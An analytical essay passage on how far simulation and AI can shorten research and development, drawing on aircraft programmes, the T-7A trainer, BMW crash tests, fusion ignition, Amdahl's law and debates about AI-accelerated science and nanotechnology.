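Ashton and colleagues tested more carefully what counts as outside that range. On slat and flap settings that the network had not seen, its average error in surface pressure was about 5%, and the error stayed at that level even for flaps extended further than in any training example. But when they trained the same network only on low angles and tested it on high ones, the error rose to 49%, and its predictions of lift were worse than guessing the average lift for every case. The network had learned how smooth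 flow changes with the shape of the wing, but its training data contained too little separated flow for it to learn how a wing stalls.

Training on fewer examples had a similar effect. The error in surface pressure was 4.5% with 1,260 simulations, 13% with 210, and 42% with 35. Generating all the data took about 16 times as much computing as the training that Ashton and colleagues report.

Data from other vehicles can replace some of these simulations. Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, trained one network on six collections of cars and wings, then gave it up to eight simulations of a new kind of shape. It needed 8 to 16 times fewer new simulations than a network trained from scratch to reach the same error. The table gives the average error in pressure, friction and velocity:

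| New shape | Pretrained, no new simulations | From scratch, 8 simulations | Pretrained, 8 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified car | 31% | 34% | 9% |
| Submarine | 52% | 33% | 9% |
| Combat aircraft | 52% | 23% | 10% |
| Airliner with slats and flaps | 90% | 63% | 33% |

The submarine result is impressive because the network had not been trained on any flow of water. Of the four cases, only the airliner, from the collection by Ashton and colleagues, still has an error far too large for choosing between designs. It is also the case where each new simulation takes hundreds of processor-hours and where manufacturers still rely most on the wind tunnel.

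## Virtual prototypes and the length of development programmes

Testing fewer wings shortens one task in developing an aircraft. The company also has to design and make thousands of other parts, build test aircraft and satisfy regulators. If those tasks take as long as before, airlines may not get the aircraft any sooner. To see whether simulation speeds up development, we need to compare the time from the decision to build a product to its first use.

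### What a virtual prototype contains

A virtual prototype is a computer model of a whole product. It starts with a three-dimensional drawing of every part in its place. Engineers add the material and weight of each part, then connect the drawing to models of how the product behaves. For an aircraft, these might include finite element models of the structure, flow simulations, and models of the engines and sensors so that the flight software can run as it would in flight.

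A computer can check whether parts fit together using only the geometry in the drawing, by testing whether their shapes overlap. A product with 100,000 parts has about 5 billion pairs of parts, but the program can skip every pair that is far apart. The result is reliable as long as the factory makes the parts accurately. If ten parts in a row can each be 0.1 millimetres too long or too short, their total length can be off by up to 1 millimetre.

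Predicting how the parts behave is much harder than checking that they fit, because it also depends on the equations, the materials and the loads. A virtual prototype can therefore show correctly that every pipe and cable fits inside a wing, but be wrong about whether the wing will shake.

### The Boeing 777

The best-known example of checking fit by computer is the Boeing 777. *The Boeing 777* (Glende, 1997) describes the process from the perspective of the programme's chief engineer for systems. Engineers drew the aircraft on about 2,200 workstations linked to eight mainframe computers, refining rough shapes until the drawings were good enough to manufacture from. They also assembled the parts on screen, looked for collisions and used a computer model of a human body to check access. This digital preassembly replaced the full-scale physical mock-up.

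Boeing wanted to catch mistakes before they reached the factory. If a duct runs through a beam and nobody notices until assembly, engineers have to redraw the parts, and the factory may have to change its tools and rework aircraft it has already built. Boeing aimed to halve such changes and errors. According to Glende, changes and fitting problems fell by 60% to 90% compared with the 767. A reorganisation probably contributed, because Boeing also put designers, factory staff and often suppliers into up to 238 joint teams.

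The new tools raised the cost of development, though Glende projected that less rework would cut the whole programme's cost by 15% to 20%. He doesn't report that the tools shortened development.

Boeing also did more physical testing on the 777 than on earlier models. It ran the engines through 3,000 cycles on the ground, built a laboratory that connected the aircraft's real electronics, and loaded one airframe until the wing broke. To test for metal fatigue, it put another airframe through a simulated flight every four minutes, day and night, and planned to cover three lifetimes of use. If a lifetime is 40,000 flights, that test takes at least 11 months, and checking the drawings faster does not shorten it.

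### Four airliners

The table compares four Boeing aircraft. The 777X is a new version of the 777 with longer, folding wings and new engines, and the 777-9 will be the first model in service.

| Aircraft | Launch | First flight | Entry into service | Launch to service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 767 | July 1978 | September 1981 | September 1982 | 4 years 2 months |
| 777 | October 1990 | June 1994 | June 1995 | 4 years 8 months |
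| 787 | April 2004 | December 2009 | October 2011 | 7 years 6 months |
| 777X | November 2013 | January 2020 | 2027 (first delivery, expected) | 13 to 14 years |

In July 2026, Boeing's *Seventh 777-9 completes first flight* (2026) gave 2027 as the date of the first delivery, after more than 4,800 hours of test flights. The company repeated that date on its October earnings call, according to 金融界's *波音(BA.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Air Data News' *Boeing 777-9 certification slips into 2027, FAA chief suggests* reports that the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hopes to certify the aircraft early in 2027.

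Programmes have become longer, even though Boeing tested far fewer wings for the 787 than for the 767. Boeing's original schedules weren't much shorter than those of its past programmes either. It intended to deliver the 787 in 2008, about four years after launch, roughly as long as the 767 took. According to Airways, Boeing planned the first 777X delivery for December 2019, six years after launch.

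### Why the comparison is difficult

Much else changed between the programmes, so these dates don't show that simulation failed to save time. The 787 was the first large airliner with a body and wings made mostly of carbon-fibre composite. Boeing also gave suppliers much more of the work, and some large sections reached the assembly line unfinished. An aircraft of the same complexity might have taken longer without computers, or Boeing might not have attempted it.

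At least one delay to the 787 came from a wrong prediction. In a load test in May 2009, small areas where the wing joins the body came under more strain than the computer model had predicted. Boeing had to reinforce them, and the first flight moved from June to December. A more accurate model could have saved most of those six months, but they were a small part of the aircraft's total delay of more than three years.

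The 777X had a different mix of problems. One Mile at a Time's *Boeing 777X Deliveries Delayed Again, As Certification Issues Drag On Into 2027* lists poor engine durability, a door that blew off in a stress test, a strike in 2024, and the two fatal 737 MAX crashes, after which regulators examined new designs more closely. FLYING's *Boeing Delays Delivery of 777X Again* reports that the FAA was concerned about the maturity of the design and about a test flight in which the nose moved up or down without a command from the pilot. Better simulation might have revealed the engine, door and pitch problems earlier. It could not have prevented the strike, and regulators who have lost confidence in a company may want more physical evidence regardless of its simulation results.

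Four aircraft from one company are too few to separate these causes, but they show that large improvements in simulation are not enough to shorten a programme.

### The T-7A trainer

The T-7A is a better test, because its makers promoted digital design as a way to develop aircraft faster. The US Air Force will use the two-seat jet, made by Boeing and the Swedish company Saab, to train fighter pilots. Boeing took two prototypes from design to the flight line in under 36 months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Boeing Unlikely to Meet Revised T-7 Schedule*. They first flew in late 2016. Boeing also expected its methods to save money, and it won the contract in September 2018 with a bid as much as $10 billion below what the Air Force thought the programme would cost.

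The clearest benefit was in assembly. Suppliers make the parts so precisely that they can drill the fastener holes in advance, so workers no longer have to drill tens of thousands of them by hand. Boeing told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that this had reduced assembly hours on the test aircraft by 80% and raised quality by 50% (GAO, *Advanced Pilot Trainer*, 2023). Boeing's figures are consistent with experience on the 777, where the computer model also worked well for making parts fit.

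The escape system was much less successful. In an emergency, an explosive cord shatters the canopy and small rockets push the pilots' seats out through the hole. To test this, engineers put dummies in a cockpit, drive it along rails on a sled and fire the seats. In tests before February 2023, the blast was strong enough to cause a concussion in more than 20% of escapes, against an Air Force limit of 5%. The cord was coiled directly over the pilot's head. Large pieces of canopy also stuck to the dummies, and the parachute could jerk the pilot dangerously if it opened when the seat was at the wrong angle. The risks were greater for average and small pilots than for large ones.

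Using less explosive reduced the pressure a lot in the February 2023 test, but the Air Force still wanted at least seven more tests. It planned to run one every three months, which would take almost two years. The previous gap between tests had been more than 15 months, and at that rate seven tests would take almost nine years. A sled run is over very quickly, so most of the 15 months went on getting results, analysing them, agreeing on design changes with Boeing and preparing the next test. Officials blamed part of the delay on a disagreement with Boeing over how to apply the injury standard.

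The T-7A also had trouble flying with its nose high. The Air Force wanted it to be very manoeuvrable at an angle of attack of 25 degrees, but air flowed over it unexpectedly and its wings moved when they shouldn't have. An engineer on the programme told GAO that such behaviour is hard to predict in a wind tunnel or on a computer. That fits the difficulty of simulating air that has separated from a wing. Engineers expected to fix this by changing the flight software instead of the aircraft's shape. Boeing planned to finish the software in mid-2023, but Air Force experts expected five or six more versions, each taking about six months.

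Between October 2019 and February 2023, Boeing's two prototypes made only 42% of 794 planned test flights because of weather, maintenance and operational problems. Boeing kept one prototype flying by taking parts from the other.

The quickly built prototypes also made the aircraft seem closer to completion than it was. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says in *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)* that it will not use data from them in its final evaluation because they differ too much from the later aircraft.

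### Kendall's verdict and the 2029 date

In May 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, cited the T-7A as evidence that digital design could not radically reduce the time and cost of development. He said that engineers can't learn from a digital model how a design unlike their earlier ones will behave, so "you end up having to do testing just as we always have".

Kendall's point applies well to the airflow problem, where engineers had no validated model. It is too broad as a judgement on digital design, because Boeing's methods seem to have made assembly much faster. Boeing told The War Zone that flight tests could still bring surprises in conditions such as high angles of attack (*T-7A Delays Compound Pilot Shortage, Expose Digital Engineering Pitfalls*).

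The schedule has since slipped further. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, says that Boeing and the Air Force will finish most development testing by April 2028 and the rest by May 2029. It attributes the latest delays to extra engineering analysis, software that took longer than expected, and too few aircraft ready to fly because of problems with maintenance staff and spare parts. MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029* (2026) reports that the full-rate production decision has moved to January 2029. The test office also puts the decision in the fiscal year that begins in October 2028.

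| Milestone | 2010 estimate | 2018 plan | 2023 plan | Position in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development starts | November 2012 | September 2018 | – | started September 2018 |
| Production in small batches approved | September 2016 | December 2023 | February 2025 | approved April 2026 |
| Full-rate production decision | September 2017 | September 2025 | January 2027 | January 2029 |

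The aircraft is now more than 11 years behind the 2010 estimate, but almost six of those years passed before development officially began. GAO attributes that early delay to the Air Force's decisions about funding and priorities. The 2018 plan is a fairer test of digital design. It allowed seven years from the contract to full-rate production, and the programme will now take more than ten.

The War Zone compares this with the T-38, the trainer that the T-7A will replace. Engineers designed the T-38 with slide rules, and it entered service in 1961, less than two years after its first flight. The T-7A took about nine years from its first flight to reach the Air Force's training command. The comparison is not quite fair, because the T-38 had no flight software to perfect, and the Air Force added moderate injuries such as concussion to its 5% limit only in 2016. The T-7A's nine years also include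 almost two before Boeing had a development contract.

### Which delays simulation could have prevented

The wing movement is the best candidate for a problem that a more accurate flow simulation could have revealed before the first flight, when engineers could still have changed the shape as well as the software. Some of the later software versions might then have been unnecessary. But such a simulation would have to reliably predict separated airflow on a new shape, which researchers still find hard.

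Simulation could have solved only part of the escape problem. Engineers can compute the pressure from an explosion in a cockpit, and a good calculation might have shown them that they shouldn't coil the cord above the pilot's head. But they also needed to know how much pressure causes a concussion in an enclosed space, and Boeing and Air Force officials told GAO that there was little test data on this and few ways to assess it. Simulation could not have made up for the missing data or settled the argument over the injury standard.

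Bad weather, missing parts and a lack of maintenance staff would have delayed flights even if every prediction had been correct. Accurate predictions might have reduced the number of flights the programme needed, so these problems would have delayed it less. But testers would still have needed some flights to show that the predictions were accurate.

The T-7A contract may have added to the delays. The aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia suggested to The War Zone that Boeing had bid too little, and that digital engineering can't make up for a lack of resources. Boeing denied that the programme was under-resourced, although it had already lost $1.1 billion on the contract. Will Roper, who led the Air Force's push for digital design and now runs a digital engineering company, also blames fixed-price development contracts for past poor results.

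GAO's figures do not break the delay down by problem, and the problems overlapped. Fixing the software a year earlier would not have brought the aircraft into service a year earlier if the escape system was still unsafe.

### Digital tools in other weapon programmes

GAO's 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. The average time to deliver a first usable capability has risen to over 12 years. GAO recommends digital engineering as one way to speed things up, based partly on its earlier studies of leading companies, but few programmes use it as GAO advises. Of the 48 it examined for this:

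- 4 had or planned a full digital twin, a model of the whole system that data from the physical one updates automatically
- 7 had or planned a full digital thread, which gives everyone involved access to the same current data
- 4 had started or planned to test a complete digital prototype in simulated operating conditions

With numbers this low, the 12-year average is little evidence of what the tools could achieve. The other programmes may still use simulation. Under GAO's definition, the T-7A has no digital twin, although the programme uses a digital model and Boeing calls the aircraft a "pathfinder" for digital design. The definition requires live data from a physical system, so it excludes many of the models that engineers use before they have built anything.

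Programme offices told GAO that digital twins need a large initial investment in software, data and specialists, and that checking the models takes a lot of time. Some offices had trouble moving data between classified networks. Early projects may therefore take longer before later ones benefit.

The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which the Army has chosen to pioneer digital engineering, may become a more useful case. The programme received two virtual prototypes in July 2025 and plans the first flight of a physical one for early 2028. Army leaders want production to start 18 months earlier than planned, but an analysis during the 2024 design review found that it could start as much as 18 months late. The aircraft is still gaining weight, and officials say the rush to deliver the physical prototype has limited how much weight they can remove from it. The Army has not yet shown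 whether its digital methods will save time.

Many programmes also start before their main technologies are ready. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered a fast track meant to take no more than five years with technology that still needed development. Staff shortages are also common, and 37 of the 48 programmes reported cuts. Simulation might help with immature technology if the physics is well understood, but it does little to help a programme office that can't hire people.

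### Crash tests at BMW

Carmakers have had more success in replacing physical tests, because cars are made of familiar materials and engineers have decades of crash data to check their models against. In the 1990s, a BMW team tried to make a car protect its occupants better in side impacts. According to Stefan Thomke, a management researcher who studied the project, the team ran 91 simulated crashes and only two physical ones, and protection improved by about 30%.

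The two physical crashes that confirmed the final design took longer and cost more than all 91 simulations together. On average, a simulated crash therefore cost less than one forty-fifth as much as a physical one. Simulation let the team try ideas that would otherwise have gone untested, rather than replacing 89 physical crashes, which BMW would never have paid for.

One important idea concerned the pillar between the front and back doors, which tended to fold near the bottom. The simulations showed that strengthening it there, the obvious solution, made the car less safe because the pillar then buckled higher up, closer to the occupants. The team made the lower part weaker instead. With only a few physical prototypes, they might have strengthened the pillar and never found out why the results were disappointing.

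BMW's savings apply to one part of a car's development. The company still had to prepare its factory and suppliers, so we can't work out from this project how much sooner the car went on sale.

### The National Ignition Facility

In nuclear fusion, engineers have used simulation to predict conditions far from any they had measured. The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder that holds a capsule of hydrogen fuel about 2 millimetres wide. The heated cylinder gives off X-rays, which blow away the outside of the capsule and squeeze the fuel until its atoms fuse. Scientists there aimed for ignition, which they defined as releasing more fusion energy than the lasers delivered.

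Simulations had predicted that the original design would ignite, and the laboratory planned to achieve ignition by 2012. By the end of September that year, its best shots had released only a few kilojoules, about a thousandth of the energy eventually needed. The capsules did not collapse evenly, and some of their material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. The thin membrane that held the capsule in place caused some of the unevenness, an effect that the early simulations had not captured properly.

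Small errors matter a great deal here because fusion heats the fuel, which causes more fusion. If the fuel is slightly too cool, this feedback never builds up. A safety factor could have covered such errors, but the laser had too little spare energy for one.

Over the next ten years, researchers changed the capsule material, the laser pulse and the shape of the target, using simulations to choose the changes and experiments to correct the simulations. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. Before that shot, scientists had used machine learning to combine simulations with data from earlier experiments, and estimated the chance of ignition at more than 70%.

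## How fast a research process driven by computing could run

Boeing's aircraft and the ignition experiments fell behind schedule for several reasons at once, and faster computing would have helped with only some of them. A simple model of a project shows how much this limits the overall gain:

T = C/s + n·t + q

*T* is the total time. *C* is the time that thinking and calculation take today, and *s* is how many times faster they become. *n* is the number of test rounds that must run one after another, *t* is the time per round, and *q* is the fixed time for manufacture and approval.

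Consider an invented project with 60 months of thinking and calculation, ten rounds of testing that take 4 months each, and 20 months of manufacture and approval. The total is 60 + 10 × 4 + 20 = 120 months. The table shows what happens as parts of it get faster:

| Change | Calculation (months) | Tests (months) | Manufacture and approval (months) | Total (months) | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
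| None | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 | 1 |
| Calculation 10 times faster | 6 | 40 | 20 | 66 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited computing | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 2 |
| Unlimited computing, 3 rounds | 0 | 12 | 20 | 32 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited computing, 10 rounds of 1 month | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 4 |
| Unlimited computing, 3 rounds of 1 month | 0 | 3 | 20 | 23 | 5.2 |
| Unlimited computing, no tests | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 6 |

Making calculation ten times faster saves 54 months, and making it infinitely fast would save only 6 more. After that, the team can save time only by running fewer or faster tests, or by shortening manufacturing and approval.

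The last row holds only if an untested design works the first time. If each attempt instead works with probability *p*, and the team discovers a failure only after the full 20 months, the average time is 20/*p* months. Three rounds of testing followed by a working design take 32 months, so skipping the tests is faster on average only if *p* is above 20/32, or about 63%.

The stages of a real project also overlap. If the team did half of the calculation while waiting for test results, the project would take 90 months before computing got any faster. Unlimited computing would cut that to 60 months, a speedup of only 1.5 times.

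### Amdahl's law

The effect of faster calculation follows Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. If a fraction *f* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

In the invented project *f* is 60/120, or 0.5, so the speedup can never exceed 2.

Duraisamy applies the law to whole fields of research. Perhaps 90% of the work in pure mathematics is reasoning and routine labour that AI could speed up, which limits the overall speedup to a factor of 10. For commercial aviation Duraisamy suggests 30%, which gives a limit of about 1.4. These percentages are guesses, and the limit is very sensitive to them when *f* is high. If the figure for mathematics were 80%, the limit would be 5, and at 95% it would be 20.

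Duraisamy also accepts that the proportions could change if AI produces tools that shorten the other stages. In the model, AI would then reduce *n*, *t* and *q* as well as raising *s*. Most of the disagreement about research speed is over how far AI could do this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect large speedups, start from the same arithmetic in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1 hour 12 minutes, a speedup of only 2.5 times. But they think the comparison overstates how much experiments slow research, because better thinking can let a researcher run fewer or quicker tests, whereas a faster car doesn't shorten the time spent in the shop.

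### Getting more from each round

A laboratory that runs more tests in each round may need fewer rounds. Suppose a team wants to find the highest temperature at which a process works, out of 1,024 possible settings. If it runs one test per round and halves the range each time, it needs ten rounds. If it runs 31 evenly spaced tests per round, each round divides the range by 32, so two rounds are enough. In the invented project, going from ten rounds to two would save 32 months but take 62 tests instead of 10.

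This works because the team knows in advance what all 31 tests should be. It works much less well when a device fails for an unknown reason and the team can't design the next test until it finds out why.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest replacing one slow, reliable test with many quick, less reliable ones. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, provided their errors are independent. If a drug harms people but not mice, testing it on 25 times as many mice gives the same wrong answer and makes researchers more confident in it.

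They also suggest measuring many things in one complicated experiment and putting more thought into interpreting the results. A team could also build a device that works whichever theory is right. They say the designers of the GPS satellites did this by including one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. This approach is practical with two possibilities, but five yes-or-no uncertainties give 32 combinations.

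Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. The example supports the idea that people can make experiments much faster once they work on the bottleneck. It also shows that developing the faster methods can take most of a project, since this one took only 13% less time than planned.

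Yudkowsky and Soares think a good enough reasoner could sometimes skip the wait for a test. They count eight years before astronomers tested Einstein's general relativity on new data, during the 1919 solar eclipse. Careful physicists could have accepted the theory earlier, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. The eight years seem to start in 1911, when Einstein published a figure for how far the sun bends starlight. That figure was half the true value, and he corrected it in 1915 by improving his theory, before anyone had measured the effect.

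Reasoning can replace some experiments, but Einstein was looking for a simple law and already had very precise measurements of Mercury's orbit. A drug developer who wants to know whether a new molecule damages the liver has no simple law to find, and often no earlier measurement that contains the answer.

### Data, instruments and approval

Timothy Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. He starts with chess, where programs kept improving after they beat the best human players. A chess program can learn by playing against itself because the rules specify exactly what every move does, but a program that designs batteries has no complete set of rules for how a battery ages. Lee calls gathering data "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation", in a line quoted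 by a reader in the comments.

Another commenter expects much more from a superintelligence but agrees that its simulations would need outside data. The two disagree mainly about how much it could improve on human engineers' current simulations.

Lee's argument is strongest where nobody knows the equations, or where the result depends on facts about a particular object. It is weaker for small molecules, because chemists can generate reliable data from the Schrödinger equation, as they did to train Skala. Even where measurements are needed, each new design doesn't necessarily have to wait for new ones, since AlphaFold reuses the same measurements for every new protein.

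In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin withdraws much of an earlier essay on why she was not worried about AI. She now expects the industry to create fully intelligent minds eventually. She still thinks an AI must interact with the physical world to master it, because papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. She is willing to bet that no drug will enter clinical trials without a laboratory test on cells or molecules before the animal tests.

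She could easily win that bet without research being slow. She claims that *n* will not fall to zero. In the invented project, three one-month rounds would add only 3 months to the 20 needed for manufacture and approval.

How much a team learns in each round depends partly on its instruments. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, describes a white blood cell chasing bacteria. The best method for studying the cell measures 20,000 variables but kills it, so researchers see only one moment of a chase in which the cell keeps sensing and correcting its course. According to Plesa, no existing tool is at once fast, harmless to the cell and broad in what it measures. A better instrument might therefore save more rounds than a better analysis of existing data. AI could help design one, but it would save no rounds until someone built it.

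In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) focuses more on the last term, *q*. She expects regulation and slow, laborious clinical trials to limit medicine more than ever, and argues that spending billions to speed up research before the trials will not fix this. If a drug spends two years in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval, removing the laboratory stage makes the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. Teslo compares this with housing, which has become more expensive despite decades of better building technology. Governments could shorten approval, so *q* is not fixed like the growth rate of a cell, but accurate simulation would not shorten it automatically.

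### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two groups. In his 2024 essay he asks how much more intelligence would help with a task when other things are in short supply. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five things that could limit the returns to intelligence in this way:

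- the speed of the outside world, including how fast cells and animals grow
- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

He nevertheless predicts that powerful AI would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold speedup. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

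His main reason is that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks more talent would make these discoveries much more frequent. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This delay suggests that insight was scarcer than experiments. The example may be unrepresentative, though, because people remember the discoveries that somebody could have made earlier and rarely list the ideas that needed a new measurement first.

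Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both are 100-fold speedups, but the distinction makes sense if each project has a minimum duration and many projects can run at once. Suppose every project takes five years however much computing it gets. A thousand independent teams could then finish a thousand projects in five years, but a treatment that depended on three discoveries made one after another would take 15. Amodei thinks that researchers have to repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn things they can't deduce, and that most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another.

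He also expects better drugs to need shorter trials. There is a good statistical reason for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 16 × (σ/δ)²

where δ is the average benefit and σ is how much results vary between patients. A drug with a benefit of 0.2σ needs about 400 patients per group, while one with a benefit of 0.8σ needs only 25. Amodei points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they arguably could have done it in about two.

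A drug's side effects are no easier to find when its benefit is large. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000. If the side effect takes two years to appear, they must also wait that long. Amodei suggests that better animal and cell models, or even simulations, could reduce the number of trials, which would be particularly useful for drugs against ageing.

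Amodei has not changed his estimate much since. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he expected change to be "extremely fast, but not instant", but was slightly less certain about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as fundamental scientific discoveries. In September he repeated that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*).

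Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports that in November Amodei again spoke of compressing a century of progress into a decade, but said that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and clinical trials would still take time. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and other doctors consider Amodei's ten-year timeline for cancer impossible. Amodei made that prediction to investors deciding whether to buy shares in his company, which is a reason to give more weight to his arguments than to his confidence.

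### A field whose experiments run on computers

AI research is a useful check on these arguments because nearly all its experiments are computations. In November 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

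*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) contrasts this with informal staff reports that AI tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. O'Shei attributes the difference to researchers being able to write and debug an experiment much faster but still having to wait for computers to run it.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the limit those two numbers would imply. If a twelvefold speedup of part of the work doubled the overall rate, that part was about 55% of the original work. Even an infinite speedup of the same part would raise the overall rate to only 2.2 times the original. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup, the limit would be between 1.3 and 3.7.

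Those limits hold only if the rest of the work stays as slow as before, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. AI could choose better experiments or make each one use less computing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The twelvefold figure is weak evidence, since people often misjudge their own productivity. Still, one would expect a large gap between the two numbers if experiments took up much of the time, even in a field that needs no animals, furnaces or wind tunnels.

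### Whether AI will find better approximations

The sceptical case would be much weaker if AI found approximations far better than those scientists use now. A team might then need very few tests, even if the first two premises of the argument from computing cost are right and exact simulation stays out of reach.

Suppose that six of the ten rounds in the invented project are needed because calculations are inaccurate. Three more supply missing facts, such as how impure the material is when a factory makes it, and one checks the finished product. With unlimited computing and perfect approximations, the team would need only the other four rounds. The project would take 4 × 4 + 20 = 36 months, which is 3.3 times as fast as today. Most projects would divide their rounds differently, though, and nobody has good data on the split.

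Algorithms that AI found in 2026 make this possibility harder to dismiss. One of them refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which showed that experts can be wrong about the limits of computing. But that algorithm has no practical use, so it is little evidence that hard calculations will soon be fast.

A physics calculation from September is more relevant to computing time. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026), a science writer and former theoretical physicist, describes a challenge he set for AI companies. He deliberately chose a problem that researchers knew in principle how to solve but that seemed to need too much computation. The task was to calculate a scattering amplitude, which gives the probability of an outcome when particles collide, to the ninth in a series of increasingly difficult corrections. Claude succeeded about a month later.

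An expert's judgement that a calculation needs too much computing is therefore not very reliable evidence that AI can't do it. But the calculation concerned N=4 super-Yang-Mills, an unusually symmetrical theory that doesn't describe the particles in our world. Its symmetries give mathematicians many possible shortcuts, while a disordered alloy or a turbulent flow near stall offers far fewer. Neither of the two results makes predictions about real materials more accurate.

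AI can also search for algorithms quickly because a computer can check each attempt. Duraisamy expects AI to take over tasks whose success is clear and easy to verify, and notes that in turbulence research even the goal is sometimes unclear. Success is easier to check in simulations of electrons than in most of physics, because the energy of a trial wavefunction is never below the true ground-state energy. When two trial wavefunctions for the same molecule give different energies, the lower energy is therefore closer to the true one. An AI could compare thousands of such methods without a laboratory. Turbulence and liver models have no equivalent score, so an AI would need detailed simulations or measurements to tell whether a new model was better.

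Gwern argues instead that people often get around a hard problem by changing it. A warehouse robot doesn't need to see as well as a person if it can follow lines painted on the floor. Similarly, a designer can choose materials and shapes whose behaviour is easy to predict, as bridge engineers do when they use ordinary steel and keep the stress on it well below its yield strength. An AI that needed to avoid testing could restrict itself to such designs, though it would sometimes give up performance. The best solar-cell material, for example, may be difficult to simulate.

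Gwern also argues that small advantages add up. By his figures, a chess program that would win 94% of games against the best human player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages add up in design too. If a machine depends on 100 decisions and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole design is right only 37% of the time. Cutting the chance of each mistake to 0.1% raises that to 90%. A more careful designer could therefore need far fewer rounds even with the same simulations. Care helps less with effects that nobody has thought of, like the one that shook the Millennium Bridge.

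### Molecular nanotechnology

The disagreement is sharpest over molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines by putting individual atoms or molecules in exact positions. In one proposed method, a sharp tip carrying a reactive group of atoms presses against a surface in a vacuum, leaves an atom behind and moves to the next position. Repeating this could in principle build stiff, diamond-like parts such as gears and bearings.

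Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra as arguing that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop this technology, or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, "a year or two into this process". Sarah Constantin thinks an AI trained only on digital data will not invent it. Both could be right, because Cotra's AIs might direct laboratories and build equipment. Their speed would depend on how many rounds of experiments they needed and how long each took.

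The calculations have to be accurate because errors accumulate. A part with a million atoms needs an error rate of about one in a million per placement, or it will usually contain several mistakes. Suppose that a placement goes wrong when heat pushes an atom over an energy barrier into the wrong position, and that the chance of this is

error rate = exp(−E/RT)

where *E* is the extra energy needed for the wrong outcome. At room temperature, an error rate of one in a million requires an *E* of about 8.2 kcal/mol. If a calculation overestimates *E* by 3 kcal/mol, the real error rate is about 160 times higher, and the part contains roughly 160 mistakes instead of one.

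The designer could cool the machine so that a fairly inaccurate calculation would be good enough for this kind of error. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, 77 kelvin, *RT* is only about a quarter as large as at room temperature. Even if the true *E* were just 5.2 kcal/mol, the error rate would be less than one in 10¹⁴. Cooling would not help if the tip changed shape, or if the atoms reacted in a way that the designer had left out of the calculation.

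Many of the mechanical parts would be easier to simulate than the reactions that build them. If a gear is stiff and turns slowly, its bonds neither break nor form, so a designer can use a fast force field that doesn't model electrons explicitly. Developers of new force fields still need data to check them against. Biologists have measured a huge number of protein structures, but nobody has a comparable collection of data on diamond-like machine parts or the reactions that would make them. Accurate quantum calculations could provide some of the missing data, especially since carbon and hydrogen are among the elements that coupled cluster handles best.

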